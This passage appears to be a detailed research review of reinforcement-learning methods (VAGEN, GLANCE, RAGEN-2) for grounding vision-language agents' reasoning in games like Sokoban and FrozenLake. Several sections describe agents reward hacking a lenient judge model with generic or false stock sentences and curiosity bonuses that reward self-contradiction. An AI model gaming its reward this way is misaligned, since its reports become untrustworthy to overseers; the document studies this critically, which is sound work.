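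Noise may be part of the explanation. The paper is inconsistent about the lowest-variance problems. Its main text reports that the task gradient nearly vanishes, while a figure caption reports substantial gradients that carry almost no useful signal. GRPO, a common training method, can produce such gradients because it divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards, which magnifies small random differences. Training on low-variance problems with both regularization terms off would help distinguish the effects of noise from those of regularization. If the traces still became generic, regularization could not be responsible.

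### Filtering out uninformative problems

The remedy doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Before each update, Wang and colleagues rank the problems by reward variance and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. If eight problems have variances of 5, 4, 1 and five zeros, the total is 10, so the first two are enough. The agent still attempts the other six, but the results don't affect the update.

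In one Sokoban comparison, filtering kept an average of 3.2 of eight problems. Success rose from 12.9% to 23.6%, and the mutual information estimate from 0.83 to 1.80. In a separate test, filtering also shortened each training step by 26% to 41% because the model had fewer examples to learn from. Keeping the problems with the lowest variance instead reduced both success and dependence on the input.

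Filtering helps most when some problems are much more informative than others. In one FrozenLake setup, where reward variance was similar across problems, it lowered success by five points. Luck can also make filtering less reliable. If the ice is slippery, identical choices may earn different rewards, and the filter cannot distinguish this variance from the kind that reflects better decisions. Filtering's advantage disappeared when the game was almost completely random.

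### Results for a vision-language model

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two games, with the board presented either as text or as an image. These are the best success rates that it reached during training:

| Game and input | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, text | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| Sokoban, image | 65.0% | 77.0% |
| FrozenLake, text | 16.0% | 69.5% |
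| FrozenLake, image | 19.5% | 79.0% |

The large improvement in FrozenLake isn't evidence that the model's reasoning began to follow the image. The paper gives no mutual information figures for this model, so it is unclear whether template collapse occurred without filtering or whether filtering prevented it. The model may simply have learned the game better because training concentrated on problems where some attempts succeeded and others failed. The gain was also nearly as large with text, so most of it probably didn't depend on vision.

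The other evidence about visual agents is the length of their traces. Traces became shorter during training in runs that included simulated robot manipulation, indoor navigation and questions about space. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of template collapse, but in one of these runs a Sokoban agent was trained with their filter, which is supposed to prevent collapse. Agents may also write less as they learn which details matter. VAGEN's trained agents also developed stock phrases, which are similarly ambiguous because a fixed sentence pattern can still contain the right position for the box.

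A test that matches a visual agent's reasoning to its input would need to isolate the image. In *RAGEN-2*, the input includes the instructions, earlier actions and the agent's previous traces as well as the observations. An agent that kept repeating its earlier wording would be easy to match to the right input even if it ignored every new image. Changing only the latest image while keeping the text the same would reveal this.

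### Dependent on the input and always wrong

An agent can get a perfect matching score even if its descriptions are false. Suppose a box is equally likely to be on the player's left or right, and the agent always writes "right" when it is on the left and "left" when it is on the right. Every description is false, but the matching test still identifies the input every time, and the traces share one bit of mutual information with the input, the most possible here.

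The agent could still play well if it also learned to go left after writing "right". A reward for task success would then reinforce the false sentence along with the correct move. Detecting the swap requires comparing the description with the true state, because high mutual information shows only that the trace varies with the input. Low mutual information does show that a trace reveals little about the input, even if some of its sentences are true.

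## Does rewarding accurate descriptions and predictions ground the reasoning?

A grounding objective is a training signal meant to stop an agent from describing a scene falsely. It rewards the agent when what it writes matches the true state. Wang and colleagues built one into VAGEN in October 2025. They first trained agents to write reasoning traces in several formats without this reward, then added it to the format that had performed best.

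### Five tasks and five formats

All the agents started from the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The team used five tasks:

| Task | Goal | What the agent sees | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target | The whole board | 3 turns of up to 3 moves |
| FrozenLake | Reach a gift without falling into a hole | The whole board | 3 turns of up to 3 moves |
| Navigation | Find an object in a simulated house and stop near it | A first-person view | 4 turns of up to 5 moves |
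| PrimitiveSkill | Move objects with a robot arm | The workspace from outside, plus a list of coordinates | 3 turns of up to 2 actions |
| SVG Reconstruction | Write drawing code that reproduces a picture | The whole picture | 2 turns |

Navigation is the only task in which much of the scene is hidden from the agent. In PrimitiveSkill, the coordinates come without names, so the agent has to match them to the objects in the picture.

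The five formats differed in what the agent had to write before its action. The scores are success rates, except in the SVG task, where they measure how similar the two pictures are.

| Format | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | PrimitiveSkill | SVG | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
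| Description only | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Prediction only | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Description and prediction | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Stanford AI Lab says in its account of the work that the combined format was best on every task, but in its own table, agents that wrote only a prediction did better in FrozenLake. In Sokoban, agents that wrote no reasoning did as well as those that reasoned freely, and in the SVG task the format hardly mattered.

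The overall averages depend heavily on PrimitiveSkill, the robot-arm task. Without it, the description-only format averages 0.69, slightly more than free reasoning (0.68) and slightly less than the combined format (0.72). PrimitiveSkill accounts for more than half of the combined format's lead over free reasoning. Most of that share comes from one subtask, putting an apple in a drawer and closing it, where free reasoning never succeeded and the combined format succeeded 88% of the time. Every subtask score is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that the team tested each subtask on only eight cases.

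Small differences in the other columns may also be noise. Free reasoning scored 0.57 on Sokoban here but 0.43 in another comparison in the same paper. That gap is more than three times the combined format's lead on that task.

The training algorithm mattered at least as much as the format. With the same combined format, GRPO scored 0.54 overall and another common method scored 0.55. Training did not reward any of these agents for accurate descriptions or predictions, so the scores show which format helped them learn the tasks, but not whether what they wrote was accurate.

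### Rewarding a match with the true state

To reward accurate descriptions and predictions, Wang and colleagues needed to automatically score how well a sentence matched a scene. They first tried CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image, but it was not sensitive enough to fine spatial detail. That makes it poorly suited to scoring Sokoban descriptions, where "the box is left of the player" and "the box is right of the player" differ by one word but require opposite moves.

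They then took the true state directly from the simulator and turned it into text, such as "box0 is at the same row and to the left of the player". A judge model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared this text with what the agent had written. The agent's reward for its world model on each turn was

reward = 0.5 × match(ŝₜ, sₜ) + 0.5 × match(ŝₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the true current state, ŝₜ is the agent's description of it, sₜ₊₁ is the true next state, and ŝₜ₊₁ is the agent's prediction of it. In the simplest version, a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. Over a three-turn game of Sokoban, an agent could earn up to 3 points for true statements, compared with 10 for solving the puzzle. An agent could therefore learn to describe the board even if it never solved a puzzle.

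The judge is given the true state but not the image the agent saw, so it checks whether the agent's statements are accurate, not whether the image supports them. This matters little for descriptions in Sokoban, but in Navigation, an agent that correctly guesses the direction of a lamp it has never seen can earn the same reward as one that has seen it.

### Assigning credit to turns, then to tokens

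VAGEN's basic version adds up an episode's task rewards and assigns the total to the episode's last token. The training algorithm then passes that signal backward through everything the agent wrote. If the agent described the board correctly on its first turn and wrongly on its second, the total does little to distinguish the two descriptions.

The full version first calculates an advantage for each turn. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. If rₜ is the reward for turn t and Vₜ is the critic's estimate, then

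δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

The first line measures how much better or worse the turn went than the critic expected. The second line adds a share of the next turn's advantage, because an early turn may have made a later success possible. The settings γ and λ control the size of that share.

Suppose the critic forecasts 1.5 points for a turn, with half a point each for the correct format, a true description and a true prediction. The agent uses the correct format, but its description and prediction are both false, so it receives only 0.5. If γ is 1 and the critic's forecast for later turns stays the same, δ is −1. This penalty applies in full to the turn with the false statements, in part to earlier turns, and not at all to later ones.

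The algorithm then places the turn's advantage on the turn's last token and passes it backward through the turn's other tokens. This shows which turn went wrong, but not which sentence. If an agent describes the board incorrectly and then predicts the outcome correctly, both sentences receive a signal from the same combined reward. Only changes in the critic's estimates within the turn can separate them. Giving each field its own reward would be more precise.

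### A higher score, mostly from one game

The table compares the basic version with VAGEN-Full, which adds the reward for accurate descriptions and predictions and the new credit assignment. In the SVG task, VAGEN-Full adds only the credit assignment because the task has no changing world to predict.

| Task | Basic version | VAGEN-Full |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| FrozenLake | 0.71 | 0.74 |
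| Navigation | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| PrimitiveSkill | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SVG | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The small trained model scored higher overall than GPT-5 (0.75), although GPT-5 had no training on these tasks. Sokoban accounted for 60% of the improvement. Wang and colleagues present the gain in PrimitiveSkill as evidence of better generalization. If each subtask had eight test cases, that gain would be two more successes in 32 attempts.

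VAGEN-Full gained only two points in Navigation, where a good world model should help most because the agent has to keep track of things it cannot see. GRPO, which used the same format without rewarding accuracy, scored higher (0.85). In FrozenLake, VAGEN-Full did slightly worse than the agent that wrote only predictions and received no reward for their accuracy (0.76).

Wang and colleagues also tried other models, but only on Sokoban:

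| Model | Basic version | VAGEN-Full |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The largest model gained 29 points, while the smallest gained only 3. A model may need to read the board fairly well before a reward for correct descriptions can help it, but three models from two families are too few to tell.

Some evidence suggests that the reward for truth contributed to these gains. In the training curves, adding that reward alone consistently improved on the basic version, while adding the new credit assignment alone gave significant but inconsistent gains. Training was most stable with both. With free reasoning, the new credit assignment left the Sokoban score unchanged at 0.43, so the reward for truth may explain much of VAGEN-Full's 18-point gain on that game.

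*Beyond Prediction* trained the same base model with VAGEN on four of the tasks and obtained much lower scores. The average scores, with equal weight for each task and the standard Sokoban puzzles, were 0.51 for the basic version and 0.64 for VAGEN-Full, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 in the original paper. VAGEN-Full's improvement over the basic version was larger, however. The agents in *Beyond Prediction* had different turn limits and their words were sampled more randomly, which may account for some of the difference between the papers.

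### What the judge accepts

The reward can encourage only what the judge model checks. In Sokoban, the judge checks whether a description gets the main directions right, and the agent needs to state only one relationship between two things on the board. In one example from the judge's instructions, "The box is above the player" counts as correct when the box is above and to the right.

That description leaves out whether the box is directly or diagonally above the player, which the agent needs to know. Moving up may push the box in the first case but won't touch it in the second. The judge would approve the description in both cases. If all eight compass directions were equally likely, "above" would fit three of them, so an agent that ignored the picture would often be right.

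In Sokoban, the judge is told to pass a prediction immediately if the box and target end up in the same place. The puzzles need at least five moves and allow three per turn, so a solved puzzle takes two or three turns. If the judge follows this instruction, a third to half of the predictions in a solved game pass whether or not they are accurate, and the accuracy reward on those turns is an extra reward for winning.

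In FrozenLake, a prediction also passes automatically when the player reaches the goal. Otherwise, it must mention the goal and give a direction that leads toward it. The instructions give the example "if player is left of goal, moving right is correct".

This rule checks whether the agent intends to do something useful, rather than whether it correctly predicts what will happen. Suppose the player is to the left of the gift, with a hole between them, and the agent moves right. The sentence "The player will move right toward the gift" passes even though the player falls into the hole. "The player will fall into the hole" is true, but it fails because it doesn't mention the gift. The judge's general guidance refers to the danger of holes, but the requirement to mention the goal takes priority.

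The Navigation instructions first tell the judge to accept a reasonable plan even if the exact directional terms differ, but then contradict this by requiring exact terms such as "left" or "ahead" and ruling out "near" and "closer to". As a result, "I will move left" can pass, but a prediction such as "I will be near the lamp" fails even if it is true. PrimitiveSkill has the strictest accuracy test, where any coordinates the agent gives must be within 10 millimetres of the true ones.

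Some leniency is reasonable because an agent doesn't need to describe every tile, and rewarding it for doing so would encourage long lists of irrelevant facts. The judge could check only the relevant details, such as whether the box is in line with the player or a hole is in the way.

### The same sentence on different boards

Some agents learned to write generic sentences that scored well with the judge. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Late in training, a FrozenLake agent wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" in different situations. Wang and colleagues show two examples with the true states: the player had reached the gift in one, but the gift was still above and to the right in the other.

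The second sentence should have failed, because it gives no direction and the player had not arrived. The paper doesn't report the judge's verdict, so GPT-4.1 nano may have passed it by mistake. But even a judge that followed every rule would always pass the sentence on the winning turn, so an agent that often wins can collect that reward without predicting anything specific to the board.

In another late FrozenLake trace, the agent correctly places the gift to the left but also reports a hole on the right, though the true state lists none. The judge's final rule concerns only the direction of the goal, so the invented hole may not reduce the agent's reward.

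Wang and colleagues discuss reward hacking mainly in FrozenLake, but two of their late Sokoban examples have a similar problem. In one, the agent predicts that the player will go left and then "push the box left to the target". The other prediction is the same, with "right" in place of "left". In both true states, the target is directly above the box, so pushing the box sideways cannot put it there. The direction word fits the position of the box, but "to the target" describes what the agent is supposed to achieve.

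Some stock phrases are true. In another late Sokoban trace, the agent correctly says that the player is below the box and the box is below the target. Agents also settled into standard phrasing without the reward for truth, so the judge did not cause all the repetition. A reward for truth should discourage template collapse, since one fixed sentence cannot be true of every board, but this effect is weaker when a description passes automatically or is very general.

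The new credit assignment method seems to have made the reward hacking worse. Wang and colleagues saw the hacking most clearly in agents trained with this method, which they call a "double-edged sword" because it makes agents better at raising whatever the reward measures.

The judge in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives the image and must reject responses that a model could have written without seeing it, as well as stock refusals that merely list the objects in the picture. Such a judge would probably reject "The player will be at the position of the gift." But a judge that relies on the image can misread it, whereas VAGEN's judge has the true positions.

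### Extracting facts and penalizing repetition

To reduce hacking, Wang and colleagues stopped asking the judge for an overall verdict. A language model instead converts the agent's sentences into a structured list of objects and relationships, and a program compares this list with the correct one. The score is

F1 = 2 × correct facts ÷ (facts stated + facts in the correct list)

Suppose the correct list has three facts about the positions of the player, box and target:

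| What the agent states | F1 |
|---|---|
| One fact, correct | 0.50 |
| Two facts, both correct | 0.80 |
| Three facts, two correct | 0.67 |
| Three facts, all correct | 1.00 |

Unlike the original judge's score, this score falls when an agent leaves something out or adds a false detail. For example, an invented hole would lower it, as long as holes were among the facts the program compared.

The program also tracks the sentences the agent writes most often. In Sokoban, the agent lost 0.1 points if it used one of these sentences and its F1 score was below 0.7. The F1 condition matters because a common sentence may be correct for the current board.

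The penalty is small, though. If a stock sentence earned half a point when right and lost 0.1 when wrong, it would still gain points on average as long as it was right more than one time in six. An agent could also avoid the penalty by rewording a false sentence. The reworded sentence would still earn a lower F1 score for being wrong, but the penalty itself encourages new wording, which may be just as unrelated to the board.

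Wang and colleagues do not report how often agents used stock sentences before and after this change, or how much it improved the accuracy of their traces. They also suggest a simpler filter that withholds the reward from text that fails a basic check, such as whether it mentions a valid action in a grid game.

### Better play is indirect evidence

VAGEN-Full's higher scores show that the whole training method helped agents complete tasks. The scores don't measure how often the agents' descriptions and predictions were true, and the paper doesn't report that rate before and after training. Its claim that reasoning improved rests largely on printed examples, which include both correct spatial relationships and the stock sentences.

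Success may have risen because the reward for accuracy taught the model to read the board better, which would improve its moves whether or not it relied on its own sentences. Rewards on every turn may also have helped because they gave the agents more to learn from, and some of those rewards were for winning. Researchers could test this by training a second group of agents with equally frequent rewards for something unrelated to the board. If the agents rewarded for accuracy still played better, the improvement would depend at least partly on what was rewarded.

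Training can also change trace quality and task performance by very different amounts. Bourigault's preference training made invalid traces much rarer among a small model's correct answers but barely improved its accuracy. In VAGEN, task performance may have improved more than trace quality.

The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make in Sokoban. A model other than the training judge should extract each stated relationship, because the agent may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. A program could then compare these relationships with the true board on unseen puzzles and count the results separately for descriptions and predictions. It should either leave out predictions for winning turns or score them like any others.

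### Later work on the traces

Li and colleagues list almost the same overall score for VAGEN-Full (0.81). They warn that an agent's verbal reasoning can stay detached from physical reality even when its visual representations are good.

*Beyond Prediction* tries to reduce false predictions by making the agent reason backward. After each turn, the model compares its descriptions of the scene before and after the action, and rates how likely each possible action was to have caused the change. The reward is

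reward = (score of the actual action − highest score of any other action) ÷ 10

The model scores actions from −5 to 5. If the agent moved right, the reward is 1 when the model gives "right" 5 and every other action −5, and −1 when it gives "right" −5 and "left" 5.

This reward doesn't need access to the true state, but it also doesn't check whether the descriptions match that state. Two false descriptions can therefore imply the correct action. For example, if an agent places both the player and the box one row too high in every description, the change between turns will still look right.

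The reward was easy to exploit. When the model could see the history while judging the cause, it could copy the action from it, and success was 0.39 in Sokoban and 0.40 in FrozenLake, slightly below the 0.41 and 0.43 for VAGEN's basic version. Hiding the history raised success to 0.58 and 0.75. Giving the reward too much weight cut Sokoban success from 0.58 to 0.29, even though the agent quickly learned to earn nearly all of the reward.

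*Beyond Prediction* reports that more than 95% of its agent's actions in Sokoban had a useful effect, compared with at most about 80% for VAGEN, and cites this as evidence of fewer hallucinations. But counting wasted moves cannot distinguish an agent that pushes a box into a wall because it falsely predicted the box would move from one that does so because it ignored a correct prediction.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* scores the predictions themselves, though only for text agents. The model receives the history and an action and predicts the text the environment will return next. An embedding model then converts the predicted and actual texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise. In the paper's experiments, this reward was harder to hack than one from a judge model.

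On ALFWorld's household tasks, this training raised success from 13.0% to 32.6% without any reward for completing tasks. When ordinary reinforcement learning followed, success reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% without the earlier training. Training the model to reproduce the next report word for word reduced success to 2.8%, so the benefit did not come simply from practice at prediction.

This is better evidence than VAGEN's that learning to predict accurately can improve an agent's actions, because the first stage rewarded only accurate predictions. But in that stage, the model predicted the results of actions it was given. An agent that learns to do this well may still write careless predictions later, when only success earns a reward. The method may also work less well for boards than for household reports. An embedding that can tell when two lists of objects are similar might still,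 like CLIP, fail to distinguish a box on the left from a box on the right.

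## Can the next image supervise the verbal prediction?

VAGEN's judge needs a description of the true state in words, which is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. But any agent that acts receives the next image anyway, and that image can serve as another check on its predictions. In May 2026, Li and colleagues introduced GLANCE, a training method that compares the agent's prediction with the image it receives after acting. GLANCE extends VAGEN and keeps its trace format, tasks and three-billion-parameter model.

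### From a prediction to an error

A sentence and a picture cannot be compared directly, so GLANCE turns both into lists of numbers:

1. The agent writes its description, reasoning and prediction. At the end of the prediction, GLANCE takes the hidden state of the model's last layer, a list of 2,048 numbers that the model uses to choose its next token.
2. A small two-layer network, the projector, converts this list into the kind of features that an image encoder produces.
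3. The environment carries out the agent's moves and returns a new image.
4. A target encoder converts that image into features. It has the same design as the agent's own image encoder, and its weights are a slow moving average of that encoder's weights.
5. GLANCE scales both lists to length 1 and takes the squared distance between them.

With ŷ for the projected prediction and y for the features of the new image, the loss is

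loss = ‖ŷ ÷ ‖ŷ‖ − y ÷ ‖y‖‖²

Each scaled list has length 1, so expanding the square gives 1 + 1 minus twice their product, and that product is the cosine of the angle between them:

loss = 2 − 2 × cos(ŷ, y)

A perfect match has a cosine of 1 and a loss of 0. A cosine of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.2. A cosine of 0 means the two lists have nothing in common, and it gives a loss of 2.

Before GLANCE, *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) used the same formula to train game-playing agents that predicted image features from past images and actions, without language. GLANCE takes the prediction from the point where the agent has just finished writing what it expects.

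### The same error as a loss and as a reward

GLANCE uses this error twice in each round of training, and the two uses push it in opposite directions:

| Step | What changes | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | The projector and the agent's image encoder | A smaller error |
| Reinforcement learning | The whole agent, including the language model | A larger total reward, of which the error is a part |
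| Averaging | The target encoder | To follow the agent's encoder slowly |

The first step freezes the language model, but the training signal still passes back through it to the image encoder. Changes to the encoder can lower the loss because the hidden state depends on the current image.

In the second step, the error becomes a curiosity reward, a bonus for ending up somewhere the agent predicted badly. Li and colleagues divide the error by a running measure of its spread and multiply it by a weight, 0.3 in Navigation and 0.1 in the other tasks. A weight of 0.5 distracted the agents from the task. An agent can describe a dead end in Sokoban perfectly and never try another route, so the bonus is meant to make it seek out situations it predicts badly. The new images then give the predictor something to learn from.

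### Why the bonus fades

The projector is small and learns quickly. As its error falls, the bonus disappears, often before the agent has explored much. Li and colleagues call this "curiosity drain". They address it by replacing the projector's weights with random ones whenever the loss has changed by less than 0.1 per step for 30 steps in a row (20 outside the two grid games). They do not reset the image encoder.

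After a reset, the random projector's output points in a direction unrelated to the image features, so the loss should jump to about 2 and then fall as the projector relearns. Li and colleagues' loss curve has this sawtooth shape, and success rose after each jump. Success usually rises during training anyway, so a comparison with agents trained without resets is better evidence. On Sokoban and Navigation, those agents learned well at first but finished with lower success than the agents with resets.

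The resets may help exploration, but the new error they create comes from the projector, since a reset doesn't change the agent's understanding of the game. Just after a reset, a true prediction about a familiar board gets almost the same bonus as a false one about a new board, because the projector can't interpret either. The error then falls fastest for common situations, so rare ones get a larger bonus.

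A loss that fell by 0.05 per step would also count as stalled and set off the trigger, even though it would drop by 1.5 over 30 steps, three quarters of the way from 2 to 0.

### Results against VAGEN

With dense rewards, the judge model rewards the agent every turn for true descriptions and predictions. With sparse rewards, the agent earns points only for the task and the format, though GLANCE also adds its curiosity bonus.

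| Task | VAGEN, dense | GLANCE, dense | VAGEN, sparse | GLANCE, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| FrozenLake | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Navigation | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| PrimitiveSkill | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| SVG | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Overall | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

GLANCE scored 0.80 with sparse rewards and almost certainly 0.86 with dense rewards. Li and colleagues write that the 0.86 came with sparse rewards, but their own table lists it under dense rewards, as does *GLANCE*, the conference poster by Li, Hou and colleagues. The VAGEN agent in that comparison also had the judge's reward, which supports the table.

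GLANCE produced its largest gain in a third comparison, where the training method gave every token in a turn the same credit. The overall score rose from 0.58 to 0.69, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the robot-arm tasks. The success rate rose from 0 to 1.00 for placing an object and from 0 to 0.63 for stacking. An agent that never succeeds at a task has almost nothing to learn from, so a bonus for trying new things could produce gains this large whether or not the agent's sentences are true.

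The paper gives no error bars and mentions no repeated runs, and results from the same group suggest that success rates can vary widely between runs. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, trained the same base model on four of these tasks, three times per method. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, success in Sokoban averaged 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.125, twice GLANCE's gain there with dense rewards. On one robot-arm subtask, PPO averaged 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.508, which is what one run at 0.88 and two at zero would produce. A jump from 0 to 1.00 in a single run is weaker evidence of improvement if chance can determine whether a run learns a subtask at all.

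Their training setup was different, though, and some methods varied far less (their own method had a standard deviation of 0.012 in Sokoban). So GLANCE's gains may be real, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

It is also unclear whether Li and colleagues retrained the VAGEN baseline or copied its scores, because its sparse scores are identical to those in the original VAGEN paper on every task. The retrained baseline in *Beyond Prediction* scored much lower.

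### Taking away the judge

If the next image can supervise the agent, it should be able to replace the judge at least in part. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the judge's reward from both methods:

| Agent | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAGEN with the judge | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| VAGEN without the judge | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| GLANCE without the judge | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

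The GLANCE paper concludes that the curiosity reward "effectively acts as a proxy for reasoning supervision". In Sokoban, the only game where the judge made much difference, VAGEN lost 16 points without the judge, and GLANCE, also without it, recovered 4 of them. GLANCE's score fell 18 points without the judge, from 0.85 to 0.67, so curiosity did not make the agent less dependent on it.

Even the 4 points are uncertain. The GLANCE agent with sparse rewards in the earlier table scored 0.74. It also had no judge, and according to the paper it differed from this one only in using a simpler method of credit assignment. Either the more elaborate method hurts performance when there is no judge, or two similar GLANCE runs can differ by 7 points by chance.

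### Can the error be small when the words are false?

Li and colleagues say their loss grounds the agent's verbal world model, on the principle that what the agent thinks should predict what it sees. But the loss uses a hidden state rather than the words themselves, and that state can draw on everything before it in the model's input, including the current image. In Sokoban, one move changes very little of the picture. If the features of two successive boards had a cosine of 0.95, a projector that ignored the written prediction and passed on the current board's features would have a loss of only 0.1.

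Words that did affect the hidden state could still be false. The agent that always swaps "left" and "right" is consistently wrong, so the projector can learn to translate "left" into the features of a board with the box on the right. The error would then fall as low as it would for an agent that wrote the truth.

The way the parts are trained makes this more likely. The language model is frozen, so when a prediction and an image disagree, the prediction loss changes the projector and the image encoder, not how the language model writes. Li and colleagues describe this as "learning to see what the agent thinks", which is nearly the reverse of using what the agent sees to correct what it thinks. The target encoder then slowly follows the image encoder, so its targets also drift toward features that are easy to predict.

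The slow averaging is meant to stop the encoders from producing the same features for every image, and training became unstable when Li and colleagues removed it. The averaging doesn't guarantee that the features keep every detail that matters, such as which side of the player the box is on. In their later work, Li, Bai and colleagues warn that two learned representations can agree while capturing nothing useful for decisions. They compare their agent's internal states with the output of a separate, frozen image encoder, which does not change during training.

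Learning to predict the next image could still make the model's words more accurate indirectly. The frozen language model depends on what the image encoder gives it, so an encoder that learns to supply the information needed to predict the next scene may also help the model describe the present one. Reinforcement learning also keeps the encoder useful for the task. Someone would have to test whether the words do become more accurate.

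### Paying for a wrong prediction

Only the reinforcement learning step changes how the language model writes, and that step rewards the agent more when its prediction error is larger. If two traces lead to the same move and the same next board, the one with the better prediction has a smaller error and so gets a smaller curiosity bonus. With dense rewards, the judge counteracts this by rewarding accuracy, but nothing does so directly when rewards are sparse.

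The incentive to write falsehoods is probably weak, because the projector keeps learning. Once it can decode a false sentence that the agent writes habitually, the agent no longer gets a bonus for that sentence. A subtler problem is that the agent finishes its prediction before it writes its moves. If it plans to go left, predicts the result and then goes right, the next image will not match the prediction, and the agent will get a bonus for contradicting itself. Guo and colleagues' predictor avoided this problem because it received the actions the agent actually took.

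The bonus may also never fade for scenes that nobody could predict. For example, a robot might face a closed door that is equally likely to lead to a kitchen or a bedroom. If the features of the two views have a cosine of 0, the best single prediction points halfway between them and has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so the loss is 0.59 whichever room appears. An agent with perfectly calibrated beliefs would keep earning this bonus every time it faced such a door. An overconfident agent that always predicted a kitchen would earn more, 1.0 on average, because its loss would be 0 half the time and 2 the other half.

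In Sokoban and FrozenLake (with slipping switched off), the current board and the moves determine the next board, so the prediction error could in principle reach zero. Unpredictable views are common in navigation, where Li and colleagues gave the curiosity bonus its largest weight. This did no obvious harm. An agent looking for a lamp has good reason to enter rooms it hasn't seen, whatever the source of the bonus, and it has only four turns, which limits how much the bonus can distract it.

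### The noisy television

Curiosity researchers have known about this trap since 1991. It is usually called the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that keeps watching a screen of static because it can never predict the next frame. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues warn that partial observability can cause the same problem even when nothing in the environment is random. They also point out that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. A GLANCE agent would do this by not following its own plan.

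A second paper from that year separates the possible causes of a prediction error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four:

- the predictor has seen few similar examples;
- the outcome is random;
- the predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple;
- training has failed to find the best predictor.

Only the first cause of prediction error makes the error useful for guiding exploration. GLANCE's bonus can include error from all four causes. For example, a closed door hides information, and a two-layer projector may be too simple for a complicated scene.

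*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the oldest remedy, which is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error over time instead of rewarding the error itself. The agent would then stop receiving rewards for watching static on a screen, because its predictions of the static would not improve. Burda and colleagues found such methods hard to run at scale, but researchers are still working on them. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), for example, tests a reward of this kind in a grid where half the cells show random pixels.

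*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) fixes a flaw in BYOL-Explore, the method whose loss GLANCE shares. In the paper's example, a player bets that a hidden die will land on six and loses. The player could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed one to five, which explains the loss. Similarly, the predictor receives a learned summary of whatever was unpredictable about the outcome, and the agent earns a bonus only for the prediction error that remains.

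In a maze where one action filled the view with random pixels, the original BYOL-Explore agent chose that action endlessly. The modified agent explored as well with the noise as without it. Li and colleagues cite BYOL-Explore but neither add such a safeguard nor test with unpredictable images.

The original method can still be useful when much of the scene is hidden. Guo and colleagues reported strong results on five of eight difficult tasks in three-dimensional worlds that the agent saw only from its own position. They limited their conclusion to environments with "fairly deterministic dynamics", a description that fits VAGEN's tasks better than a household with people in it.

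### Nobody scored the sentences

GLANCE's published results don't measure how often the written predictions were true. The tables report task success and picture similarity, and the plots show success, training time and the prediction loss, which can fall without any change in the words. Li and colleagues conclude from the agent's better play that curiosity "implicitly encourages the agent to maintain high-quality reasoning", but better play is indirect evidence of good reasoning, as it was for VAGEN.

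Predicting future images can improve even an agent that writes nothing. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies to predict a frozen encoder's features of future images, using a similar cosine loss and no bonus for errors. On a benchmark with altered scenes, success rose from 71.8% to between 72.9% and 76.2%, depending on how they built the prediction into the policy. The policies produced only movements, so the gain cannot have come from writing true sentences.

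Li and colleagues froze the language model during the prediction step to save computation and to avoid "language drift", in which training for another goal degrades a model's use of language. They list this as a limitation and suggest that small trainable add-ons might let the model's reasoning adapt without that damage. They also acknowledge that a simple projector may miss fine detail, and propose a larger one. A more capable projector would lower the error, but it would also be better at translating false sentences into the right features.

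The GLANCE paper's appendix reprints VAGEN's instructions for the judge, so most of what was needed to check the written predictions was already available. The judge played no part in training the sparse-reward agents. Running it on those agents' traces, with and without GLANCE, would have shown whether curiosity made the predictions more accurate, at least by the judge's lenient standard. Another test would be to replace a written prediction with a false one, keep the image and history the same, and measure how far the projected features move. If they hardly moved, the next image would have been supervising something other than the written prediction.

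## Do the agent's actions depend on what its reasoning says?

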